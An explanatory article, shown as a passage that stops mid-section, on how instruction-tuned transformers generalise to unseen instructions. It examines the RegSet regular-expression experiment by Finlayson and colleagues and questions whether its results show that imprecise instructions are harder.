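# How instruction-following transformers generalise to unfamiliar instructions, and why imprecise instructions are harder to execute

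## Instruction learning, unseen instructions and the meanings of “imprecise”

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a task from a written description. Users of chatbots and coding assistants often give instructions that do not appear in quite the same form in the model's training data, so researchers want to know how models handle unfamiliar instructions and what makes an instruction hard to execute. Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) suggest in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* that models may struggle with less precise instructions. Their evidence comes from an experiment called RegSet, in which the instructions were regular expressions, short formulas that pick out sets of strings.

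The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that split text into small units called tokens, represent each token as a list of numbers, and update those numbers layer by layer using attention, a mechanism that mixes in information from the other tokens. Pretraining sets the network's parameters, its adjustable values, by having it predict missing or following tokens across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. In a typical case, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) started from a model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it on about sixty datasets in about 60 hours.

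### Learning from examples and learning from instructions

Suppose a shop wants to sort its product reviews into positive and negative. The conventional approach is to collect thousands of reviews, have people label each one, and train a model on the labelled reviews. The model learns the task only from the labels, so a new task, such as finding the reviews that complain of late delivery, needs new labels. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) points out that the people who do the labelling work from a written description of the task, which the developers discard before training. In instruction learning, the model gets the description, for instance "Tell me whether this review is positive", and no labelled reviews.

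Finlayson and colleagues formally define instruction learning using an instruction language R (English, say) and a set of tasks T = {t₁, …, tₘ}. Each task tⱼ has an instruction rⱼ in R and a set of examples Dⱼ, which are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output. The model trains on the instructions and examples for only some of the tasks, T_train. It is tested on the rest, T_test = T \ T_train, where it receives only rⱼ and an input x and has to produce y. The model therefore learns a single function of the instruction and the input, whereas the conventional approach learns a separate function of the input for each task.

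Several familiar methods are limiting cases of instruction learning. If T contains one task, used for both training and testing, and its instruction is empty, the result is ordinary learning from examples. Multi-task learning has many tasks, but every test task also occurs in training, so a short tag can replace the instruction. Prompting a pretrained model provides instructions but no training examples, so the model must already have learned the instruction language in pretraining. Instruction learning is feasible because instructions share parts, so a model can learn the parts from different training instructions before it encounters them in new combinations.

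Average accuracy over all examples doesn't show whether a model can do any given task. A model that is right 70% of the time on every task has the same average as one that is right 95% of the time on half the tasks and 45% on the others. Weller and colleagues proposed measuring the share of tasks on which a model reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%. RegSet's main measure, perf@90, works the same way.

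The scores from early work on instruction learning are now only of historical interest. In 2020 Weller and colleagues released ZEST, a set of 1,251 task descriptions worded as questions about subjects such as US presidents, dog breeds and national parks, with about twenty passages of text for each. Their best model, the 11-billion-parameter transformer T5, met the 90% threshold on 12% of the unseen tasks, compared with an estimated 42% for a person. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced Natural Instructions, a set of 61 tasks with directions that researchers had originally written for crowdworkers. Later that year Wei and colleagues named the method “instruction tuning” and applied it to their 137-billion-parameter model to produce FLAN. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20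 of 25 datasets, but the same tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at tasks outside the training set. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) presented T0, which matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. RegSet followed in 2022. Its designers wanted an instruction language simpler than English, whose complexity made it difficult to say what kinds of instructions a transformer can learn to interpret.

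### How an instruction can be new

The definition requires only that a test task be absent from training. It does not specify how much the task differs from the training tasks, and researchers who report results on "unseen" instructions have meant quite different things by the term.

The mildest kind of unseen instruction is a new one from the same distribution as the training instructions. The experimenter writes or generates one pool of instructions, trains the model on some of them and tests it on the others. The test score estimates average accuracy over that pool, with each kind of instruction weighted by how common it is. If the model always fails on a kind of instruction that makes up 5% of the pool, it can still score 95%.

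An out-of-distribution instruction comes from a different pool, or from the same pool with the proportions changed. That same model would score zero on a test made up entirely of the 5% it fails, and its results on the other 95% would not have predicted this. RegSet's model executed 89.6% of new regular expressions to the 90% standard when they came from its training distribution, and 23.4% when they came from a harder one.

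That comparison mixes a change of distribution with a change of difficulty. An older result in natural language comes closer to separating the two. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a transformer with 140 million parameters, and scored it by ROUGE-L, a 0-to-100 measure of how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference answer. When they split the tasks at random, so that training included some question-writing tasks, BART scored 46 on new question-writing tasks. When they kept the whole question-writing category out of training, it scored 17. GPT-3, which they did not fine-tune, scored 33 on question writing under both splits. This suggests that the two sets of test tasks were about equally hard, and that the missing category accounts for most of BART's fall. Wei and colleagues used the stricter rule throughout. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no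 dataset of the same type, so they had to train a separate model for each type they tested.

An instruction can also be unfamiliar in a narrower sense, when it contains a new type of requirement. A model that has practised word limits and bans on commas may be asked to start every sentence with a different letter, on a subject it handles well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the IFBench test, reports that most models overfit to a small set of such constraints. IFBench's 58 constraint types are distinct from the 25 in the older IFEval, so *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) warns against treating IFBench as another split of IFEval.

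An instruction can also be unfamiliar because it describes a known task in new words. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, recruited 36 graduate students to write instructions for tasks from two standard benchmarks, and compared these with wordings from the models' own training collections. Unfamiliar wording lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points overall, depending on the model, but one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on sorting items into several categories. On seven datasets, an 11-billion-parameter model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction in unfamiliar words. The models date from 2021 to 2023, so the figures should not be applied to current ones. More recently, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) examines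 “cousin prompts”, which express similar intentions with small differences in phrasing, context or task, and argues that benchmarks built for variety of tasks and constraints miss this aspect of reliability.

Training also affects generalisation to new tasks and to new wordings differently. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that, in the T0 experiments, adding more wordings per dataset raised the median score on held-out tasks and narrowed the spread between wordings. Adding more datasets generally raised the median too, but did not reliably narrow the spread. Results on ZEST also suggest that the two kinds of generalisation differ. Weller and colleagues' best model met the 90% threshold on 22% of plain unseen questions, 16% when it also had to pass on a paraphrase, and 5% when it also had to pass on a near-copy with a different meaning, such as one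 with “canyon” in place of “waterfall”. A model can evidently recognise an instruction's general topic and still miss a word that changes its meaning.

### Three meanings of “less precise”

The word “imprecise” causes at least as much trouble as “unseen”. In their paper and the slides for it, Finlayson and colleagues describe the instructions that they suspect of being hard as less precise, more general, abstract and ambiguous, as though these came to the same thing. They do not. Take a request that someone makes on a Monday:

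| Version | Wording | What would satisfy the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Book a table for two at Luigi's for 7 p.m. this Friday. | One particular booking |
| Broad | Book a table for two at any restaurant in town for 7 p.m. this Friday. | Any of several bookings |
| Ambiguous | Book a table for two at Luigi's for 7 p.m. next Friday. | A booking in four days' time or in eleven, depending on which Friday the speaker means |
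| Underspecified | Book a table at Luigi's for this Friday. | A booking at the right hour and for the right number of people, neither of which the speaker has mentioned |

A broad request differs from an underspecified one in what the speaker cares about. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), which argues for keeping formal languages alongside natural ones, describes a task by its explicit constraints, which the wording states, and its implicit constraints, which the speaker intends but leaves unsaid. An output succeeds only if it meets both. A broad request (“indifferent” underspecification, in the paper's terms) leaves details open because the speaker would be content with any of the results, while an underspecified one (“pragmatic” underspecification) has implicit constraints that the listener must guess. The same sentence can be either. For example, “Book a table at Luigi's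 for this Friday” is broad if the speaker has no preference about the hour or the size of the table and underspecified if they do, and the wording doesn't show which. An experimenter who wants to study underspecification therefore has to know, or stipulate, what the speaker left out.

Wagner and colleagues also offer a way to measure breadth. When all outcomes are equally likely, the specificity of a task is the logarithm of the ratio of possible outcomes to acceptable ones. If eight restaurants have eight free slots each, there are 64 possible bookings. Only one of them satisfies the precise request, which gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Eight satisfy the broad request, one per restaurant, which gives log₂ (64/8) = 3 bits.

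An ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each with its own complete answer. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, instead calls a request underspecified if it lacks information without which nobody could complete the task. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which a prompt is underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a prompt for a travel assistant that omits whether to remind people about visas. The assistant can still answer, and may even mention the visa. The looser definition fits language models better, since a model will usually produce something whatever the prompt omits. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity in the narrow sense. For example, “a quiet table” is vague because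 it has one meaning but no sharp line divides quiet tables from loud ones.

Authors use these terms differently. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, call a general word such as "fruit" underspecified, while the scheme above calls it broad. Their experiment gives some reason to keep breadth and ambiguity apart. They replaced pairs of words in recipes and children's stories with invented words, then trained small transformers from scratch on the texts. Some invented words were general, such as "papango" for both mango and papaya, and others were ambiguous, such as "structalade" for both structure and marmalade. Inside the trained models, the representations of ambiguous words reflected the meaning that fitted the context, while those of general words stayed general. As the number of invented words grew, the models became worse at producing the ambiguous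 ones and were steadier with the general ones. The experiment tested word prediction, not instruction following, so it shows only that a transformer can treat general and ambiguous words differently.

### Regular expressions in brief

RegSet's instructions use an alphabet of two letters, a and b. A string is any finite sequence of these letters, including the empty string. Three operations build longer expressions from shorter ones. Union, written `|`, means “either of these”. Concatenation, written by putting one expression after another, means “this followed by that”. The star, `*`, means “zero or more repetitions”. Parentheses show what an operation applies to.

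The expression `a|ba` means “a, or b followed by a”, and specifies exactly two strings, a and ba. The expression `(ab)*` means “zero or more copies of ab”, and specifies the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on. The string aab is not in this set, because no number of copies of ab will produce it. The set of strings that an expression specifies is called its regular language. Different expressions can specify the same language. For example, `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*` both specify all the strings that contain no b.

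In instruction learning terms, the regular expression is the instruction r, the string is the input x, and the output y is True if the string belongs to the language and False otherwise. A model might train on `a*b` and `(ab)*`, with several labelled strings for each, and then be tested on `(a*b)*`, which combines the same symbols and operations in a new way.

Finlayson and colleagues chose this instruction language partly because it is unambiguous and a short program can work out every answer. An expression also specifies everything its author cares about. It can still be narrow or broad, which we can measure by counting the strings it matches up to a fixed length. With a limit of 14 letters, `a|ba` matches two strings and `(ab)*` matches eight. Even when an expression is broad, there is only one correct answer for any given string.

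## The RegSet experiment: regular expressions as instructions

Because a program can work out the answers, Finlayson and colleagues could generate many instructions and label every example correctly. They first trained and tested a model on a broad mix of expressions, called Exploration RegSet, to find out which properties were associated with errors. They then generated a second collection, Hard RegSet, from expressions with those properties, and tested how well training on either collection prepared the model for the other.

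### The task, the model and the training data

In every RegSet example, the model receives an expression and a string, separated by a space, and has to output the word True or False. For the expression `(a*b)*`, the correct output is True for the string `aabab`. It is False for `aba`, because every non-empty string that matches the expression ends in `b`.

The model was ByT5-Large, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. It treats each character as a token, whereas most language models use tokens of several letters and would split a string such as aabbab into irregular chunks. ByT5 was pretrained on natural language, which looks nothing like regular expressions, but Finlayson and colleagues expected some benefit because earlier research had found that pretraining can help even with unrelated tasks. Before fine-tuning, ByT5 did no better than random guessing. Neither did GPT-3, which they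 prompted instead of fine-tuning, even when they rewrote the expressions in something closer to English. A later test, RELIC, also uses prompting, but gives whole grammars to newer models.

The fine-tuning set had 1,000 expressions with 20 labelled strings each. The experimenters set a budget of 20,000 examples, and this ratio of expressions to strings produced the best model. They trained the model for 200 passes through the set and kept the version that was most accurate on 200 further expressions. The test set had 500 expressions, and none of their languages occurred in training.

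Finlayson and colleagues generated expressions in order of how many operators (unions, concatenations and stars) they contained, from zero to six, and kept an expression only if no earlier one specified the same language. Each language therefore appears once, in a form that uses as few operators as possible. Generating expressions purely at random would have filled the dataset with duplicates such as `a`, `a|a` and `a|a|a`, which all describe the same task. They then drew about the same number of expressions at each level where enough existed. Because there are few short ones, the training set has only 55 expressions with fewer than four operators, and 315 each with four, five and six.

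Each language appears only once in RegSet, so no test expression is a rewording of a training expression. RegSet therefore tests only generalisation to new tasks, while natural-language studies often test this together with generalisation to new wordings of a known task.

The strings have up to 15 letters, with each length about equally common except where few strings exist. The experimenters balanced matching and non-matching training strings as far as the language allowed. Only eight strings of up to 15 letters match `(ab)*`, so its 20 training strings could include at most eight matches. The test used far more strings per expression, about 200 on average, to come closer to an exhaustive check.

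### Scoring each instruction separately

On the 500 unseen expressions the model's mean accuracy was 97.1%, which sounds close to mastery. However, its accuracy reached 90% on only 89.6% of the expressions, and it made no errors at all on only 69.9%. The main measure, perf@90, is the middle one of these figures. In general,

perf@k = (number of expressions r with acc(r) ≥ k%) / (number of expressions tested),

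where acc(r) is the share of r's test strings that the model labels correctly.

Like the similar measure for ZEST, perf@90 is meant to count the tasks that a model can do, since a high average can hide complete failure on a few. A demanding threshold also suits RegSet because its labels contain no errors, so a model that had learned to interpret regular expressions should get every string right. In natural-language datasets, some reference answers are wrong or debatable, so nobody expects a perfect score. Mean accuracy can also make a model that has learned nothing look partly competent, since random guessing scores 50% on it and essentially zero on perf@90.

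The 90% threshold is stricter for expressions with fewer than ten test strings, because a single error takes the model below it. This happens only with languages that contain or exclude very few strings. It should make the smallest languages look harder than they are, but they still turned out to be easier.

### Which expressions the model failed

Finlayson and colleagues split the test expressions in four ways and calculated perf@90 for each group. The size of each group, and the number of its expressions that fell below the threshold, can be worked out from the percentages and the total of 500 expressions. Overall, 52 expressions fell below the threshold.

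| Property of the expression | perf@90, first group | perf@90, second group | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free language / not star-free | 91.9 | 71.9 | 36 of 443 / 16 of 57 |
| Up to 64 strings in the language / more than 64 | 95.1 | 57.5 | 21 of 427 / 31 of 73 |
| Up to five operators / six operators | 95.2 | 80.3 | 15 of 312 / 37 of 188 |
| All sub-expressions seen in training / at least one unseen | 95.9 | 87.5 | 5 of 123 / 47 of 377 |

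Language size, measured by counting strings up to a length limit, made the largest difference. The limit is 15 letters in the published paper and 14 in an earlier preprint, but the published maximum size of 2¹⁵ fits a limit of 14, since there are 32,767 strings of up to 14 letters. Most RegSet languages are tiny, with a median of eight strings in the training set. The 73 test languages with more than 64 strings make up 15% of the test set but 60% of the failures. This result is the basis for the conjecture that less precise instructions are harder.

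The number of operators mattered less. Mean accuracy fell only slightly as operators were added, although perf@90 dropped by 15 points at six operators. Expressions with more operators are longer and take more steps to execute, so some decline is unsurprising. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that other properties, such as size and periodicity, matter more, and did not use the number of operators when they later selected hard expressions.

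Unseen sub-expressions come closest to what people usually mean by an unfamiliar instruction. For example, the expression `(a|bba)*` contains `a|bba`, which contains `bba`. If no training expression contains `bba`, the model has to interpret a piece it was not trained on. Earlier research found that neural networks often fail at compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine known parts. The raw RegSet scores seem consistent with this, at 95.9 for seen sub-expressions and 87.5 for unseen ones.

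The difference disappeared when Finlayson and colleagues compared only expressions with the same number of operators. Those with unseen pieces were no harder, and in some comparisons they were slightly easier. An expression with more operators has more pieces, so it is more likely to contain an unseen one, but it is also harder for other reasons. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a language with two letters and three operators may be too simple to show an effect of unseen pieces. The paper's statement that 33.4% of the test expressions contain an unseen sub-expression is doubtful, because the scores in its table imply about 75%. This does not affect the controlled comparison, which doesn't depend on the overall share.

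So, at least in RegSet, a new combination of familiar symbols did not by itself make an instruction harder. The comparisons for star-freeness, size and number of operators have no similar control. The properties also overlap, so their effects can't be added together.

### Execution states

The properties in the table depend only on the expression or its language, but another kind of difficulty also depends on the string. To measure it, Finlayson and colleagues used finite automata, which are machines that read a string one letter at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The state records everything about the letters read so far that could still affect whether the string matches. Every regular language has exactly one smallest automaton that recognises it.

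The smallest automaton for `(ab)*` has three states:

- Ready: the letters so far form complete copies of ab. The automaton starts here, and if the string ends here the answer is True.
- Waiting: the last letter was an a that still needs its b.
- Failed: the string has broken the pattern, and no further letters can repair it.

For the string aab, the automaton starts in Ready, and the first a moves it to Waiting. The second a breaks the pattern and moves it to Failed, where it stays when it reads b. It has visited three different states, so aab has three execution states with respect to `(ab)*`. The string abab is longer but has only two, because the automaton alternates between Ready and Waiting.

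The model's accuracy fell as the number of execution states rose from two to six. The authors attribute this to the reader having to keep track of more when a string has many execution states, because the same next letter can call for a different response depending on what came before it. They suggest that instructions in general may be harder to follow when each step depends on a longer history, although they tested this only on regular expressions.

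They also tried a measure based on the expression as written, which they called ambiguity. It counts how many parts of the expression a letter could belong to. If the expression is `a|ab|abb` and the string is abb, a reader going from left to right can match the first a with any of three parts. This measure did not predict errors well. (It has nothing to do with ambiguity in the sense of an instruction with two meanings.)

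### Periodicity and the limits of attention

The table divides languages into star-free and others, a distinction from an older theory of what transformers can compute. A language is star-free if it can be described using only union, concatenation and complement, where complement means "every string except these". Despite the name, a star-free language can also have an expression with a star in it. For example, the language of `a*` is star-free because it contains every string except those with a b in them. The language of `(ab)*` is also star-free, because its strings are the ones that do not begin with b, do not end in a, and never have the same letter twice in a row.

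The language of `(aa)*`, which contains the strings of a's with an even length, has no such description. The strings aaaa and aaaaa both begin and end with a, and every a has only a's next to it, so the only way to tell which string belongs is to count. Only the remainder after dividing the count by two matters, and this is called modular counting. Languages that need modular counting are periodic. In this one, the answer alternates between True and False as each a is added. Star-free languages are exactly the regular languages that do not need modular counting.

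Earlier theoretical work gave some reason to expect transformers to have trouble here. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The main proof assumes "hard" attention, in which each attention head (one of the units that gather information from other positions) reads only the position with the highest score. Real transformers use "soft" attention, a weighted average over positions. With hard attention, a small fraction of the symbols can be fixed so that the first layer's heads attend to them and ignore nearly all the others. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. But changing any one symbol changes the parity, so on a long enough string, some changes reverse the correct answer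 without affecting the hard-attention transformer's output.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, looked for the problem in practice by training small transformers on 27 formal languages, one model per language, to predict which symbols could legally come next. For most languages, the training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the tests included longer ones. The transformers did well on several languages that require ordinary counting, such as balanced brackets, but had limited success with modular counting. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, handled those languages well. The transformers also did worse on some star-free languages with deeper nesting, such as `(a(ab)*b)*`.

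These models learned a single language from examples, without instructions. RegSet tests a much larger model that has to interpret many expressions, and this model shows the same weakness. Its perf@90 is 71.9 on languages that are not star-free and 91.9 on star-free languages. Finlayson and colleagues connect this result with Hahn's theory and suggest that large transformers have difficulty with any instruction that requires modular counting.

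Hahn's proof is only loosely connected to RegSet. The proof concerns strings of unlimited length, whereas RegSet's strings have at most 15 letters, and Bhattamishra and colleagues had already questioned whether it applies to inputs of practical size. The proof also does not cover every periodic language. It requires a language in which fixing a few symbols cannot settle whether a string belongs, but a single b is enough to exclude a string from `(aa)*`. A transformer that can tell odd positions from even ones could recognise `(aa)*` by checking that there is no b and that the last letter is in an even position. If a model fails on this expression, Hahn's impossibility result cannot be the reason.

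Later theory has separated what a transformer can represent from what it can learn. On representation, *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a hand-constructed soft-attention transformer that recognises PARITY perfectly. Hahn had also shown that a soft-attention transformer's answers on such languages become less confident as strings grow. Chiang and Cholak found that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values, can overcome this. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) proves that one idealised design can recognise all the star-free languages and no others. That design has hard attention and no information about positions, and each position can attend only to one side of itself. ByT5 has soft attention and receives information about positions, so this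 limit doesn't apply to it.

On the second question, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with the results of training. Small transformers with four layers failed to learn parity even when the test strings were no longer than the training strings. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples themselves was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although a network could have succeeded by memorising all 256 possible strings. Several theories had correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but most did so on the grounds that a transformer cannot represent the solution. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to training, which does not find the solution even though it exists.

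They consider sensitivity the most likely explanation. A function is sensitive if changing one symbol of the input often changes the output, and parity is as sensitive as a function can be. According to a 2024 theory by Hahn and Rofin, a network can compute such a function only with parameters so precisely tuned that the slightest change spoils the result, and training rarely finds them. Consistent with this, the small transformers did learn the parity of a few fixed positions, but seldom on inputs of 64 symbols or more.

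This theory does not fully explain RegSet either. The answer for `(aa)*` is barely sensitive on random strings, because nearly all of them contain several b's and stay excluded whichever single letter changes. On RegSet, ByT5 had more trouble with languages that need modular counting. No single theorem explains that result, and the gap may partly reflect other properties these languages share, such as size.

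RegSet's model also had to answer True or False immediately. A model that writes out intermediate steps can keep a running count in its text, which in theory removes the limit. Altabaa and colleagues found that five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, failed on parity when inputs were 128 symbols long. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length, and they don't list parity among the exceptions.

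### How the experimenters built Hard RegSet

Hard RegSet combines the properties that made instructions hardest to follow in the first stage. Its languages are not star-free and contain more than 64 strings, and each string must have more than four execution states. Finlayson and colleagues also excluded every expression in the Exploration training set.

They first used these criteria to filter the Exploration test results, which left 785 examples from 16 expressions, with a mean accuracy of 72.2%. The lowest score was 34%, for `b|(a|(a|b)b)*`, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Other low-scoring expressions included `aa(a(a|b))*|a` at 44%, `(a|bbb)*b|a` at 57% and `b|(b(a|b))*` at 72%. The last accepts b alone, or any string of even length with a b in every odd position.

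That expression is simpler than it looks, since it accepts just the string b and every string that opens with an even number of b's (including none). Its smallest automaton has six states, and it enters more than four of them only when reading a string that opens with at least three b's and has an a later on. Whether such a string is accepted depends only on whether the number of opening b's is even or odd. The model was wrong about twice as often as it was right, so it was probably following a mistaken rule. Hahn's proof doesn't explain this case either, because the language includes every string that begins with a, whatever follows.

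Hard RegSet has its own training, validation and test sets, each the same size as its Exploration counterpart. The two training sets differ considerably:

| | Exploration | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings per expression (mean) | 20 | 20 |
| Star-free languages | 86.1% | 0% |
| Language size (median) | 8 | 368 |
| Operators (mean) | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Execution states (mean) | 3.4 | 5.4 |
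| String length (mean) | 7.6 | 10.5 |

Almost every Hard expression uses the maximum of six operators (the mean is 6.0), although the experimenters did not select for the number of operators. Large, periodic languages evidently tend to need long expressions. The Hard set therefore differs from the Exploration set in expression length as well as in the three selection criteria.

### Training on one set and testing on the other

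With two training sets and two test sets there are four combinations. Finlayson and colleagues report these results, all in per cent:

| Training set | Test set | Mean accuracy | perf@80 | perf@90 | perf@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Exploration | 97.1 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| Hard | Hard | 88.9 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Exploration | Hard | 77.2 | 52.8 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard | Exploration | 66.8 | 29.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |

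On the Hard test set, perf@90 fell from 89.6 to 23.4. The model may have been unable to learn to execute these expressions, or it may have had too little practice with them. Designers of difficult benchmarks often make only a hard test set, which would not have separated these explanations. The matched Hard training set helps to do so. Training on hard expressions raised the Hard test score to 65.6. The test, the type of model and the number of training examples were the same, so the 42-point gain comes from the choice of training data.

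That still leaves a gap of 24 points between 65.6 and the 89.6 the model scored when it trained and tested on the Exploration set. In both cases the training and test expressions came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them can't explain the gap. The hard expressions were more difficult for this model to learn from 20,000 examples. Both explanations are therefore partly right, but the lack of suitable training examples accounts for more of the fall.

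The 16 hard expressions in the Exploration test set support this reading. They came from the same distribution as the training data, yet the model's mean accuracy on them was 72.2%, below its 77.2% on Hard RegSet. Sixteen expressions are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that the model already had this weakness within its training distribution. They made up only 3% of the Exploration test, so they barely affected the overall score.

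More surprisingly, after training on the Hard set, the model met the 90% standard on only 11.0% of expressions that were mostly shorter and simpler than those it had seen. A person who had learned to apply `b|(a|(a|b)b)*` would have no trouble with `a|ba`. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the model's respectable score on the Hard test does not show that it had learned what the operators mean.

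What each training set leaves out helps explain the asymmetry. Exploration RegSet is broad enough to include a few hard cases. About 14% of its training languages are not star-free, and it has some large languages and some strings with many execution states. The Hard training set contains no star-free languages, no language with 64 strings or fewer, and almost no expression with fewer than six operators, but most of the Exploration test set consists of star-free languages with 64 strings or fewer.

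The Hard set also omits many kinds of string. An automaton begins in one state and can enter at most one new state per letter, so a string needs at least four letters to visit five states. The Hard set therefore provides no training examples of three letters or fewer. It also provides few that obviously fail to match. A string that breaks the pattern at its first letter sends the automaton to a failed state, where it stays, so the string visits too few states to be included. The non-matching strings in the set break the pattern only after several letters.

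This slightly complicates the paper's conclusion. The Exploration test gives the Hard-trained model unfamiliar expressions and unfamiliar strings at the same time, and the scores do not show how much each contributed to its errors. The model may have learned more about the operators than 11.0% suggests and failed partly because it had never had to judge a string like ba. Even so, it had not learned to interpret regular expressions in general, because that includes applying them to short strings as well as long ones.

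Which of the two out-of-distribution results is better also depends on the threshold. Training on the Exploration set gives the better result at 80% and 90%, but at 100% it gives 2.0, against 3.8 for training on the Hard set. This is probably because the Exploration test includes languages with only a handful of test strings, where a model is much more likely to get everything right by luck than on a language with hundreds.

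All these scores come from ByT5-Large, the largest model that Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned for their 2022 study. They acknowledge that an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 might behave differently on Hard RegSet. The researchers expected that if larger models did master it, longer expressions and strings would make the test hard again, provided the same properties still caused difficulty.

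## Whether RegSet shows that imprecise instructions are harder

RegSet's model made far more errors on expressions that match many strings than on expressions that match few. Finlayson and colleagues infer that less precise instructions may be harder for models in general. The scores support the first claim well, but the inference depends on treating an expression that matches many strings as an imprecise instruction, and that comparison fails in several respects.

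### The argument and its hedges

The argument runs as follows:

1. The model reached 90% accuracy on 95.1% of the small languages (up to 64 strings) and on 57.5% of the large ones.
2. Few strings match the expression for a small language, so it resembles a precise instruction. The expression for a large language resembles a general one.
3. Models therefore find less precise instructions harder, in English as well as in regular expressions.

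The scores measure one model on one task. The conclusion relies on an analogy to extend them to other models and other kinds of instruction.

Finlayson and colleagues hedge this conclusion to varying degrees. In the preprint they introduce it with "Speculating further, we hypothesize", and in the published paper they "postulate" it. They are bolder in the introduction, where they "expect" the finding to extend beyond regular expressions, but in the limitations section they call confirmation in natural language "an open problem".

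Finlayson and colleagues also explain imprecision in two ways. In the introduction, less precise instructions "can be executed correctly in several different ways", so the model has to make choices and keep track of them. In the discussion of language size, precise instructions have "fewer possible interpretations". A request for a table at any restaurant in town is imprecise in the first sense, because several bookings would satisfy it. A request for a table "next Friday" is imprecise in the second sense, because the phrase has two readings. The conference slides move from the first sense to the second without presenting a new result in between. The slide with the scores for language size gives the hypothesis that "abstract instructions are harder", but the summary describes a weakness with "ambiguous instructions".

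Each regular expression in RegSet has one meaning, and every string has one correct answer. RegSet can therefore vary breadth at most, and it provides no evidence about ambiguity or missing requirements.

"Several different ways" could instead refer to routes through the expression. For example, the string aa matches `a*|(aa)*` by either route, and the answer is True both times. The researchers' "ambiguity" measure roughly captures this by counting how many parts of the expression a letter could belong to. If having choices to track made an instruction harder, this measure should predict errors, but it predicted them poorly, although Finlayson and colleagues give no figures. The measure depends on how someone writes the expression, so it may be a poor guide to what a transformer has to track, but it is the closest they came to testing their own explanation.

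### What language size counts

There are 2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2¹⁴ = 32,767 strings of up to 14 letters, counting the empty string. Five expressions show how little the number of matching strings reveals about the work of deciding whether a string matches:

| What the expression requires | Matching strings | Share of all strings | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copies of ab | 8 | 0.02% | Each letter, until one breaks the pattern |
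| Any number of a's, then one b | 14 | 0.04% | Each letter, until one breaks the pattern |
| An a at the end | 16,383 | 50% | The last letter |
| An even number of a's | 16,384 | 50% | Every letter |
| Nothing | 32,767 | 100% | Nothing |

The expression `(ab)*` has eight matching strings, one for each even length from 0 to 14. `a*b` has one for each length from 1 to 14. `(a|b)*a` matches half the strings of each length from 1 to 14, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹³ = 16,383. `(b|ab*a)*`, which matches strings with an even number of a's, has the same number of matches plus the empty string. `(a|b)*` matches every string.

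Size itself does not cause the difficulty. `(a|b)*` is the largest language, but it is trivial because the answer is always True. The two languages that contain about half of all strings differ in size by one string, yet one requires checking only the last letter, while the other is the parity problem that the small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed to learn. Among small languages, `(aa)*` and `(ab)*` each have eight matching strings, but only `(aa)*` requires modular counting.

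Every expression divides all 32,767 strings into two groups, and language size counts only the group labelled True. Swapping the labels turns the 8-string language of `(ab)*` into one with 32,759 strings. Anyone who can decide one of these languages can decide the other by giving the opposite answer, so the difference in size does not affect the computation.

Reversed languages of this kind are probably scarce in RegSet, because its expressions have no operator for "not" and can become long without one. For example, `a*|b` has two operators, but the expression that Finlayson and colleagues give for all the strings it does not match has eleven, well over RegSet's limit of six. The large languages in RegSet are therefore only those that have short expressions using union, concatenation and star, and the results for them may not apply to large languages in general.

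### Other differences between small and large languages

A small language is often easy because most of the strings outside it are obviously wrong. Of the 1,024 strings with ten letters, only ababababab matches `(ab)*`. All but one of the other 1,023 contain the same letter twice in a row, so a model that only checked for doubled letters would reject nearly every non-matching string of that length. Only ten of the 1,023 differ from the matching string by one letter. A random string also breaks the pattern early, after two letters on average, because one of the two possible letters is wrong at each point.

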